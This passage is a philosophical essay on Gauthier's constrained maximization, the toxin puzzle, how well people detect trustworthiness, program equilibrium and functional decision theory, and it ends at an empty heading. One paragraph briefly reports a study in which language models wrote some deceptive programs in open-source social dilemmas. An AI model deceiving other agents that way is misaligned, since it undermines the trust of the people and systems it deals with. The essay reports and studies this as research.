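Gauthier's original argument for his theory started from the ordinary self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected outcome for the agent. He argued that people who accept the self-interest theory do worse than people who accept his, so by its own standard they should switch. He concluded that his theory was the true one.

Parfit reports an objection suggested by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two contradict each other. If the self-interest theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends. Either way, the recommendation is no evidence for Gauthier's theory. Parfit adds that a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and had granted that those beliefs might still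 be false.

Dean thinks the dilemma is false because the two theories don't always conflict. They agree about what Gauthier calls parametric choices, in which only your own behaviour varies. If choosing a disposition is parametric, the self-interest theory could be right about that choice while Gauthier's is right overall. This assumes that other people's dispositions stay fixed while you choose yours, which Sobel had already questioned. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, suggests that Gauthier's argument may work only for a single agent who joins a population that follows simple rules and doesn't reason strategically.

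Gauthier called the choice of a disposition a "heuristic device", and Darwall takes the argument to start from an ideal of the rational person, without using the self-interest theory. This reading avoids Kagan's dilemma. But Gauthier's ideal person is whoever has the disposition that maximizes utility. Darwall asks why that end doesn't also decide whether an act is rational, if serving it is what makes a person rational. Unlike Kagan's dilemma, which affects only one version of the argument, this question is a problem for every version.

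### The toxin puzzle

So far Parfit's position seems easier to defend. He can say that the electrician should promise sincerely in April and that doing the work in October would be irrational. The difficulty is that the electrician already knows in April that doing the work would be irrational.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) isolates the difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning. You keep the money even if you then change your mind and don't drink the toxin.

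If you plan to change your mind later, you don't intend to drink the toxin. You could give yourself a reason to drink it by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, or by signing a contract that would give everything you own to your least favourite political party, but the billionaire's terms forbid such incentives, as well as hypnosis. You know now that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. Kavka concludes that people can't always form an intention just because having it would benefit them, since reasons for action limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

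If Kavka is right, a straightforward maximizer who understands his own reasoning can't sincerely promise to do something he expects to have no reason to do. The puzzle also removes the usual moral reasons for keeping a promise, since the billionaire doesn't care whether you drink the toxin and nobody suffers if you don't. Anyone who would drink it must think that having formed the intention is itself a reason to drink it.

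Gauthier thinks that you should drink the toxin. He imagines that the donor would also pay you to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that will deliver the toxin in the morning. Most people would put up with that for a million dollars. If so, he argues, it must be rational to get the same million by simply making up your mind to drink the toxin, which saves you the bad night. But the straps work by taking away your choice in the morning. Someone who thinks that freely drinking the toxin is irrational can agree that it's worth being strapped down, and even that it would be worth making up your mind to drink it if you could.

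### Resolute choice and Gauthier's later positions

McClennen defends cooperation by appealing to resolute choice. A resolute chooser picks the best plan available and then carries it out, because she judges each step as part of the plan. In April the electrician can compare a swap, worth 2/3, with no swap, worth 1/3. In October, if he is resolute, he still sees the wiring as the second half of the swap. McClennen holds that a resolute chooser never acts against her preferences at the time of choice, because her preferences among acts depend on the plan the acts belong to, as well as on the outcomes each act would produce from then on. For that reason, McClennen doubts that "constrained" is the right word for her.

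Most theorists regard preferences that shift with context as a mistake. McClennen replies that they are sometimes useful and hence rational. He infers that a state of mind is rational because it is useful, an inference that Parfit and Sobel both reject. Suppose that only people who don't want wealth get it. It would then be useful to stop wanting wealth, but Sobel thinks that the desire for it could still be rational.

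By 1994, Gauthier no longer held that any useful disposition makes the acts it produces rational. He instead judged ways of deliberating by their whole effect on a person's life, including the options they open up. The farmer can give a sincere assurance and later break it, but he can't *choose* to do both, because an assurance he plans to break isn't sincere. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. He should later rule out any act he could not have intended when he gave the assurance, provided that keeping his word leaves him better off than if he had never given it.

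This version seems to escape Parfit's counterexample. A man can take the drug while intending not to burn his manuscripts, and you can press the eccentric's button while intending to keep your hair. Burning the manuscripts or giving up your hair would then not carry out an earlier intention, so the 1994 account doesn't make either act rational. But you can't sincerely assure a neighbour that you will help while intending to stay at home.

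The 1994 account makes some worthwhile assurances impossible. In one of Gauthier's examples, I get 5 if you don't help me. If you help me and I return the help, there is an 80% chance that I get 8 and a 20% chance that I get nothing. That averages 6.4, so I would like to be able to promise. But if I am unlucky, keeping my word will leave me worse off than if I had never given it, so on this account I shouldn't keep it. You can foresee this. You get 9 by not helping me, 10 if you help and I am certain to help you back, and an average of only 8 if I'll do so only when I'm lucky. So you refuse, and we both expect less than if I were certain to keep my word. In 1986, Gauthier had accepted that a constrained maximizer might have to honour an agreement that she would have been better off not making.

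Gauthier's solution is to treat the single promise as part of a policy. If I make ten such deals, I can expect eight to gain me 3 each and two to lose me 5 each, so I am 14 ahead even if I keep my word every time. Keeping the two losing promises is justified by this standard because the policy leaves me better off than having no policy of giving assurances. The same restriction led Gauthier to give up his earlier defence of carrying out failed threats, except where they belong to a policy that is worthwhile overall.

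In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), written for the book's anniversary, he went further and gave up maximization as the test of a rational act. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected papers, Hurley explains the new test as Pareto-optimality, which means that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. On this view, rational people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because both do better than if each gave the best reply to the other. Because the argument doesn't start from the self-interest theory, it no longer needs the Inheritance Principle, and Kagan's dilemma doesn't arise.

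But it no longer starts from anything the Foole accepts either. Someone who cares only about his own payoff can ask why an outcome that is better for both should govern what he does. The new test also doesn't settle the October question by itself. In April, both men do better with the swap than without it. By October, the electrician has his porch and the carpenter has received nothing in return, and any change that made the carpenter better off would make the electrician worse off. To conclude that the electrician should do the wiring, we have to judge his choice from April, which a straightforward maximizer refuses to do.

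### Agreements that nobody made

Gauthier wanted people to comply with actual agreements, like the one between the carpenter and the electrician, and also with a hypothetical one. In *Morals by Agreement*, he identifies justice with the terms that rational people would reach if they all bargained together from positions that none of them had gained by making others worse off. Each person's concession in this bargain is the share of their largest possible gain that they give up, and Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, makes the largest concession as small as possible. For example, if a joint business could earn one partner at most 100 or the other at most 50, and every proportionate split in between is available, each gives up half and they get 50 and 25.

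Parfit's and MacIntosh's objections apply to actual agreements, and there are respectable replies to them. The hypothetical bargain requires everything those replies defend, and also that it be rational to act on a disposition you *would* have acquired in a situation you have never been in. If any situation counted, the principle would be absurd, since it would be rational to pull out your hair at the word "Eureka" merely because an eccentric could have paid you to acquire that disposition. So Gauthier has to explain why the bargaining situation is special. The 1994 account doesn't help. On that account, we should honour the intentions we needed in order to do what we did, such as give an assurance, but nobody gave an assurance at a bargain that never took place.

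In "Twenty-Five On" Gauthier answers that the bargaining session can't be held, but that following the principles it would have produced brings society as close as possible to being a voluntary association. That ideal is attractive to people who care about living in such a society, but may not be to someone who cares only about his own payoffs.

The original argument does support some unspoken terms. Two transparent strangers in a prisoner's dilemma who have no chance to talk will cooperate if both are constrained maximizers. Each benefits because an actual partner can see their disposition and decides to deal with them on fair terms. This gives you a reason to treat people fairly if they could otherwise refuse to deal with you. But a selfish person loses nothing when people with nothing to offer refuse, so the argument gives that person no reason to keep even the fairest terms with them.

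## Whether others can tell who will keep a promise

Constrained maximizers do well among transparent people because a cheat can't pass for a constrained maximizer. Real people can hide a good deal about themselves, so Gauthier gave a second argument, for people who are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge whether they will cooperate, "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". This argument works only if those judgments are accurate enough, and Gauthier worked out how accurate they must be.

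### How accurate the judgments must be

His condition uses three probabilities, which Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out from Gauthier's text:

- r is the probability that a randomly chosen person is a constrained maximizer.
- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognize each other and so cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognize him while he recognizes her, so that he exploits her.

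The exploiter gets 1 and the victim 0. Mutual cooperation pays u″ and mutual defection pays u′.

A constrained maximizer starts from u′, which is what she gets when nothing special happens. With probability rp she meets another constrained maximizer and they cooperate, which adds u″ − u′. With probability (1−r)q she falls for a straightforward maximizer and loses u′. On average she gets

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1−r)qu′.

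A straightforward maximizer also starts from u′. With probability rq he exploits a constrained maximizer, which adds 1 − u′, so he averages

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

She does better when rp(u″ − u′) is greater than rq(1 − u′) + (1−r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

In the tradesmen's swap, each job is worth twice what it costs to do, so u″ is 2/3, u′ is 1/3, and the right-hand side simplifies to (1+r)/r. The last column of the table gives the threshold for a swap in which each job is worth nine times its cost, so that u″ is 0.9 and u′ is 0.1.

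| Share of constrained maximizers, r | p/q needed, job worth twice its cost | p/q needed, job worth nine times its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | about 2.1 | about 1.14 |

If one person in ten is constrained, constraint is the better policy only when two constrained people are at least eleven times as likely to find each other as one of them is to fall for a cheat. If they find each other 90% of the time, a cheat must succeed in no more than 8% of his attempts. If nine people in ten are constrained, that limit rises to about 43%. For the ordinary swap, the required ratio never drops below 2, however many people are constrained, because a successful cheat gains 2/3 and a successful cooperator only 1/3.

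Because the condition depends on r, the same person might do better constrained in one town and worse in another. If people judge well enough to make p/q equal to 3, constraint is the better policy only where more than half the town is already constrained. If people also copy whoever is doing better, the constrained share would tend to rise in a town that starts at 60% and fall in one that starts at 40%.

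Gauthier had earlier claimed, in "Reason and Maximization", that the constrained maximizer does better because she has some chance of making agreements and the straightforward maximizer has none. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, points out that this chance must be large enough to outweigh the losses from occasional exploitation. He also thinks that the translucency condition is more demanding than Gauthier suggests, because each player must be able to detect dispositions and it must be common knowledge how well each can do so. The electrician, for example, has no reason to become trustworthy if he wrongly believes that the carpenter can't detect his disposition.

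### Accidental exploitation

Gauthier's q, the probability that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained maximizer, counts only cases where the straightforward maximizer recognizes his victim. But a straightforward maximizer defects whoever he thinks he is facing, so in a plain prisoner's dilemma the real risk of exploitation is higher than q. Gauthier also ignores the case where one constrained maximizer mistakes another for a straightforward maximizer and exploits her by accident. Franssen corrects the argument by adding this case, and discusses which values the translucency parameters can take.

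For the tradesmen, restoring both omissions doesn't change the threshold. Suppose that each person judges independently, and that a constrained maximizer trusts another constrained maximizer with probability a and mistakenly trusts a straightforward one with probability m. Gauthier's p is then a × a and his q is a × m, so p/q is a/m. If we count every possible meeting, including the accidents, the constrained maximizer averages (1 + ra − (1−r)m)/3 and the straightforward one averages (1 + 2rm)/3. The constrained maximizer does better when a/m is greater than (1+r)/r, the same condition as before. The omissions cancel whenever u′ and u″ add up to 1, as in both columns of the table, but not for every set of payoffs.

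The ratio a/m is easier to think about than p/q. It is how many times more likely people are to trust an honest stranger than a dishonest one. It also shows why p and q can't vary freely. For someone who trusts everybody, a and m are both 1, and for someone who decides by tossing a coin, both are 1/2, so the ratio is 1 in either case.

Franssen finds that, even with this correction, two rational people choosing their dispositions will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

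### How well people judge strangers

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can predict who will cooperate in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Strangers talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, and each person then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, with payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0. Players chose in private and also predicted what each partner would do. About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Players were right 81% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57% of the time when they predicted defection. If they had picked defectors at random, they would have been right 26% of the time.

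This is much better than guesswork, and Frank and his colleagues took it as support for the idea that honest people can find each other, but it doesn't meet Gauthier's condition. The percentages imply that players trusted about 89% of the people who went on to cooperate and about 60% of those who went on to defect. If we treat the cooperators as constrained maximizers, a/m is about 1.5, but with r at 0.74 the condition requires about 2.4. To meet it, players would have needed to spot 62% of the defectors, and they spotted 40%. The same accuracy would have been enough on the more valuable swap, where the condition requires only about 1.2.

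Later studies found less evidence that observers can tell. In *An Experiment on the Hypothesis of Involuntary Truth-Signalling in Bargaining*, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten (2000) had onlookers watch pairs of people bargain face to face and guess whether each bargainer had a hidden cost. The onlookers did slightly better than chance, but the visible course of the bargaining explained the difference, so there was no sign that faces or voices had given anyone away. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2012) showed people a television game that ended in a prisoner's dilemma with real money. On average, viewers rated cooperators only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors.

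Detecting lies is even harder. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from more than 24,000 people who judged statements without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They accepted 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, which makes a/m about 1.15. At that ratio, the condition fails for the ordinary swap however many people are honest, and holds for the more valuable swap only if at least about 83% of the population is already honest. The comparison is a little unfair to Gauthier, since most of the judges had only a short statement to go on, while a carpenter can ask around.

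People may also choose partners well without being able to tell who will cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Orbell and Dawes on a prisoner's dilemma that players can decline to play. They suggest that people often predict others' behaviour from their own, so cooperators expect cooperation and take part, while defectors expect defection and stay out. Suppose each player gains 2 if both cooperate and loses 1 if both defect, a defector gains 3 against a cooperator, who loses 2, and staying out pays nothing. If nine partners in ten would cooperate, a cooperator who always plays averages 1.6. A defector who always plays averages 2.6, but a suspicious one who stays out of half the games averages 1.3. In their 1993 experiment, people who intended to cooperate did better when they could decline to play, and those who intended to defect generally did worse. Participants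 who expected cooperation did so because they tended to cooperate themselves, not because they could discern their partner's character. The cooperators' advantage in these games therefore depends on defectors underestimating how many others will cooperate. In the example, a defector who knew the true odds would always play and earn more than a cooperator.

Gauthier would respond to evidence like this by saying that people should get better at detecting others' sincerity. Esmaeili quotes him as calling it "actually irrational" to fail to cultivate or exercise that ability. But people gain less from practising as cheats become rarer. With r at 0.95 and m at 0.6, a constrained maximizer loses only 1% of a full payoff per meeting to cheats, so she has little reason to practise, and cheats would benefit from moving to a town that had stopped checking.

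### Promises between strangers

Promises change how strangers treat each other, even when they can't read each other's faces. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg paired anonymous participants, A and B, for a single game. If A stayed out, each got $5. If A went in, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had kept the $14 or the die roll had failed, so B had no reputation to protect.

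Without messages, 56% of the As went in and 44% of the Bs rolled. When B could first send A a written message, 74% of the As went in and 67% of the Bs rolled. Many of the messages were promises, though nothing enforced them. An A who went in could expect $10 times the share of Bs who rolled, or about $4.40 without messages and $6.70 with them, compared with a certain $5 for staying out.

Charness and Dufwenberg argue that people keep promises because a promise raises the other person's expectations, and people feel guilty about disappointing them. Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tests this explanation. Pairs exchanged messages, and Vanberg then gave half of the decision-makers a new partner without telling the partners. Decision-makers who had switched could read what the new partner's previous counterpart had promised. They therefore faced someone who expected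 just as much, but to whom they had promised nothing themselves. About 73% of those who had made a promise to their own partner kept it, whereas only about 54% of those whose new partner had received a promise from someone else acted on it. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own word, apart from what others expect of them.

These results are mixed for the translucency argument. The promises worked without any contact that might have revealed character, so a carpenter may have good reason to rely on a stranger's word even if he can't judge the stranger's character. But a straightforward maximizer can type a promise as easily as anyone else. The promises helped the As only because enough of the Bs were not straightforward maximizers, and the experiments give straightforward maximizers no reason to change.

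### Plans that leak

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use a similar idea for a different purpose. In their model nobody needs a special disposition. Each player maximizes as usual but believes that his partner may notice if he changes his mind about cooperating. Let c be the cost of cooperating and b the benefit it gives the other player. Let β be the probability that the partner cooperates, and α the probability that a partner who would have cooperated detects a planned defection and defects too. Cooperating is then worth βb − c, and defecting is worth β(1−α)b. Cooperation is at least as good when

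αβb ≥ c.

If α is zero, this is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and defection is the better choice. For the tradesmen, b is twice c, so α times β has to be at least 1/2. An electrician who thinks there is an 80% chance that the carpenter will cooperate needs to believe that the carpenter has at least a 62.5% chance of catching him if he plans to cheat. In the swap where jobs are worth nine times their cost, a 14% chance of detection is enough. Capraro and Halpern note that a player needs less confidence in the other's cooperation when the benefit is larger and the cost is smaller.

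This gives a straightforward maximizer a reason to cooperate without requiring him to accept that a useful disposition makes the acts it produces rational. But it doesn't give the electrician a reason to do the wiring in October. Signs of his intentions matter only if the carpenter can still respond to them, and by October the carpenter has already built the porch. He may be able to tell that the electrician will never do the wiring, but α is zero because he has nothing left to withhold. Splitting the two jobs into stages would help, as it does with reputation.

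### Agents that read each other's programs

A computer program can be fully readable in a way that a person can't. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz has players of a single prisoner's dilemma submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. Consider the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 2/3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1/3. So neither gains by switching, and two selfish players can cooperate even if they don't trust each other and will never deal with each other again.

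Checking for identical text is fragile, since one extra space makes two otherwise identical programs defect on each other. A program could instead work out what the other will do, but programs that try to simulate each other can get stuck. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of one player who adopts "do the same as the other" while the other adopts "do the opposite". Both rules can't be satisfied at once, and programs written to follow them are likely to enter an endless loop and never make a move. Peter Danielson wrote a program that approximates constrained maximization. It cooperates with copies of itself and defects against unconditional defectors, but some opponents still leave it unable to move. He also wrote a "reciprocal cooperator", which does equally well against copies of itself and unconditional defectors, and better against unconditional cooperators because it exploits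 them.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues, avoids the loops with mathematical proof. Their program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this about the programs, so it can also prove that both cooperate. Each program then finds the proof and cooperates. The programs need not have the same text.

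Language models can now write such programs for one another. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs in social dilemmas where each side could read the other's code. Some of the programs cooperated, some aimed only for the highest payoff, and some were deceptive. Open code therefore lets each side check the other's program, to the extent that it can understand the code, but doesn't make the program's author cooperative.

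Being able to read an agent's program isn't enough unless the reader can be sure it will run as written. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same problem for people who can see each other's intentions, questioning why either should expect the other to carry out an intention when there is a benefit in ignoring it. The encyclopedia suggests that transparent agents may be better off if they can form irrevocable "action protocols". Danielson's programs don't have this problem because a program doesn't reconsider. But an AI agent's program may not run as written if its owner can replace it after the other side has read it.

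### Reading an organization

The encyclopedia also suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than people, because they may have to deliberate publicly before they act. For example, the malaria charity agreed to lend its accountant in return for the animal charity's lobbyist. Its director can't see into the other director's mind, but she can read the other charity's rules. If those rules let it withdraw from a swap only by a board vote and with a month's notice, she learns something useful, since a month is long enough to call the accountant home. In Capraro and Halpern's terms, such a rule raises α, though it would hardly do so if the other director could rewrite it in an afternoon.

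An outside audit lets the malaria charity check that the animal charity follows its rules, and the audit's timing matters as much as its accuracy. If an auditor reports in December that the lobbyist never left the building in October, the report informs future partners about the animal charity's reputation but comes too late to help the malaria charity.

Past conduct is also evidence, and it is stronger evidence when the promise was harder to keep. If an honest charity keeps a hard agreement nine times out of ten and an opportunistic one keeps it three times out of ten, one kept agreement gives an a/m of 3. Two independent ones give 9, which is still not quite enough for the ordinary swap when only one charity in ten is honest. If the agreement was easy to keep, the honest charity might keep it 95% of the time and the opportunist 90%, so the ratio is barely above 1. A partner can therefore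 infer very little from a long record of keeping easy promises about whether a charity will keep a hard one.

Being readable can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. Gauthier's constrained maximizer insists on nearly fair terms, partly because others can offer almost no gain to anyone known to accept any improvement on non-cooperation. An organization that publishes its rules should therefore be careful about publishing the worst deal it would accept.

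Parfit objects that a self-interested person would do best to appear trustworthy while really being prudent, since he would get into the same agreements and could break them whenever that benefited him. Gauthier replied that we are too translucent for such deceit and would sometimes fail to conceal our intentions in a negotiation. But failing sometimes is not enough to make honesty the better choice. In a town where half the people are constrained maximizers who always recognize one another and catch every cheat but one, a constrained maximizer averages 1/2. The undetected cheat averages 2/3, because he gets 1 from every constrained maximizer he meets. He would do better to become one himself only if they saw through him more than half the time, however well they detect other cheats.

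Gauthier's argument gives most people some reason to be trustworthy in valuable deals with discerning partners, but gives skilled liars very little. An organization may find it harder than a person would to keep pretending to be trustworthy, because the staff who carry out its real plan have to know it, and any of them could reveal it. But a sincere organization can become opportunistic without anybody having lied, if the people who meant to keep an agreement leave before it falls due.

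## Functional decision theory and the choice of policies

On Gauthier's account, a person first becomes trustworthy and then, once she has the benefit, needs a reason to keep acting that way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, leave out the first step and argue that the hitchhiker who has reached town should pay his rescuer even if he never trained himself to be honest. Their argument depends on what he should imagine would happen if he refused.

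### What to imagine when choosing

Most decision theorists agree that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about how to calculate it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she imagines taking each option and changes only her act and its effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she asks how well she would expect things to go if she learned that she had chosen that option.

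CDT and EDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone. The contents are fixed before you choose. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because doing so yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, whether or not the million is there. A follower of EDT takes only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. Under EDT, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking the opaque box alone and $11,000 for taking both.

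EDT does worse in the smoking lesion problem. Here smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because not smoking is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, although it doesn't affect whether she has it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that you should take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because the predictor works out what you will decide and the lesion doesn't. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other stays the same. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that both *subjunctively depend* on it. Two calculators that both happen to be pink have no such connection. A good predictor has a model of your decision, so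 under functional decision theory (FDT) you shouldn't imagine deciding differently while her prediction stays the same. According to FDT, you should choose the output of your decision procedure that would have the best results, counting every place where someone runs or models that procedure.

They write the difference in the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal models, where do(X = x) means setting X to x and recalculating only what lies downstream of it. If V is the agent's payoff and x is what she has observed, the two theories pick the act a that maximizes

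- CDT: E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]
- FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a map of what depends on what. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction doesn't causally depend on the act, so causal decision theory (CDT) holds it fixed when comparing acts. Functional decision theory (FDT) lets the prediction vary, because it depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

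Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a new answer to the prisoner's dilemma in which you play against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as you do. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two followers of causal decision theory (CDT) defect and get $1,000 each. Two followers of FDT cooperate, even without a promise, contact or future dealings, because both will do whatever their shared reasoning concludes.

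### The hitchhiker's expected losses

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the fare is $1,000, dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. A follower of CDT won't pay once he is in town. Neither will a follower of EDT, since he already knows that he is safe and paying would only be evidence that he has lost $1,000. The driver nearly always detects this and leaves them in the desert.

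A follower of FDT compares the two policies, taking the driver's 99% as the chance that she judges either kind of traveller correctly.

| | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver is mistaken (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay in town** | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| **Don't pay** | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

For a driver with accuracy a, paying costs $1,000a + $1,000,000(1 − a) on average and not paying costs $1,000,000a. Paying is better when a is greater than 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025, so the driver only has to be very slightly better than a coin toss. At 54%, the accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found for ordinary people judging lies, paying costs $460,540 on average and not paying costs $540,000.

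The threshold is that low because the lift is worth far more than the fare. If keeping the promise costs c and what the other side provides is worth L, the break-even accuracy is L/(2L − c). The electrician's porch is worth twice what the wiring costs him, so the carpenter has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. If each job is worth nine times its cost, 53% is enough.

The learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) chooses this way. It picks a whole policy for Newcomb's problem, where a predictor reads the policy with some chance of error. With the paper's payoffs, taking one box and taking both break even when the predictor is about 55% accurate. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

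### Acting as if already committed

FDT doesn't need the Inheritance Principle that Parfit attacked, because the traveller evaluates the payment itself while standing at the cash machine. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine himself refusing while also imagining that a driver who read him correctly gave him a lift, though he doesn't think that paying now will cause the driver to have stopped. The dispute with Parfit is then about whether the traveller should imagine the refusal and the lift together.

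CDT and EDT agents in the desert would bind themselves to pay the driver if they could. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments builds on this: if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. FDT agents can skip precommitting, which takes foresight and often money.

Yudkowsky and Soares's inference doesn't hold in general. Barnett gives a counterexample in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but you get $100 off if you filled in a form last year. The best plan was to fill in the form and then join, for a gain of $50. If you don't remember whether you filled it in and think the chance is p, your expected gain from joining now is 100p − 50 dollars, so you should join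 only if p is at least one half. Behaving as though you had sent the form doesn't help if you didn't, because the gym checks its files and doesn't try to predict you. The inference is plausible only in cases like that of the driver in the desert, who does try to predict the traveller.

### Choosing a policy before looking

In the FDT formula, the observation x only determines which output the agent is choosing, and she doesn't rule out the outcomes that x has excluded. The traveller in town therefore weighs up the chance of dying in the desert even though he knows he is safe, which seems perverse. The idea is clearer when the agent chooses a whole policy, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer FDT in that form. An *updateless* agent picks the policy with the best expected result according to the probabilities she held before she observed anything, then does whatever that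 policy assigns to her situation. Wei Dai proposed the best-known version, updateless decision theory.

Updateless agents still use what they learn. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that an updateless agent who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, would have to choose avocado. Abram Demski, who works on these theories, replied that the best policy by her old probabilities is to eat whichever she turns out to like, so she would choose hummus.

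Ignoring an observation matters only when someone's treatment of you depends on what you would do in a situation that may not arise. Barnett uses a case that Vladimir Nesov introduced as "counterfactual mugging". A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks you for $5. On heads he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of $499,997.50 and the policy of refusing had an expected value of zero, so an updateless agent pays. Barnett accepts this but admits that he has no compelling argument for it in this case. He points instead to the hitchhiker, who gets his lift because he is willing to ignore the same kind of evidence. This gives only partial support, since the hitchhiker's policy saved his life, while the person who pays after tails gets nothing for her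 $5.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which earlier standpoint the agent should choose from. For a promise, the natural choice is the moment just before making it, but the theory gives no reason to stop there. If she goes back far enough, she doesn't even know that she exists. Schwarz bases an objection on this in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper that he later published. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents decided against children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. According to FDT, he should therefore have children, even though this will make him miserable.

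Barnett answers that the relevant starting point is the earliest physical thing that carries out the agent's decision procedure, which for a program would be its original source code. This rules out going back to the beginning of the universe, but in the father's case it leaves open whether the procedure began with the son or with the father he learned it from.

### The bomb

In MacAskill's main case against FDT, you must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning to death. Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. Her note confirms that she expected Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice affects no one else. According to FDT, you should take Left and burn to death, because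 if your decision procedure selected Left, the bomb would almost certainly not be there.

MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that someone certain of her situation and payoffs should take the option with the highest payoff. Demski replies that we should judge a choice by the whole process that leads people into the situation. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left saves $100 and carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning. That is a good deal for anyone who wouldn't pay more than 10²⁶ dollars to avoid the fire, and people routinely accept far larger risks to save much less. Another commenter pointed out that the case is ambiguous, because if the simulated you saw no bomb, you can take Right on seeing one without having influenced the prediction. The case is a problem for FDT only if the predictor predicted what you would do on seeing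 a bomb.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT's answer by arguing that agent and predictor depend on the same decision procedure. That is right given FDT, but someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will reject FDT for that reason. The principle also applies to the hitchhiker. Once he is in town, he is certain that paying will cost him $1,000, and nothing else is at stake, so by Guaranteed Payoffs he should keep the money. I doubt that anyone can consistently reject Left because of the principle and still think that a selfish hitchhiker should pay.

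But the two cases differ in how often the policy leads to a loss. Almost everyone whose policy is to pay the driver ends up in town, alive and $1,000 poorer. People whose policy is to take Left almost never find a bomb there. So the bomb case is about whether to stick to a policy after an astronomically unlikely failure, whereas the hitchhiker pays after his policy has worked.

### Who does better

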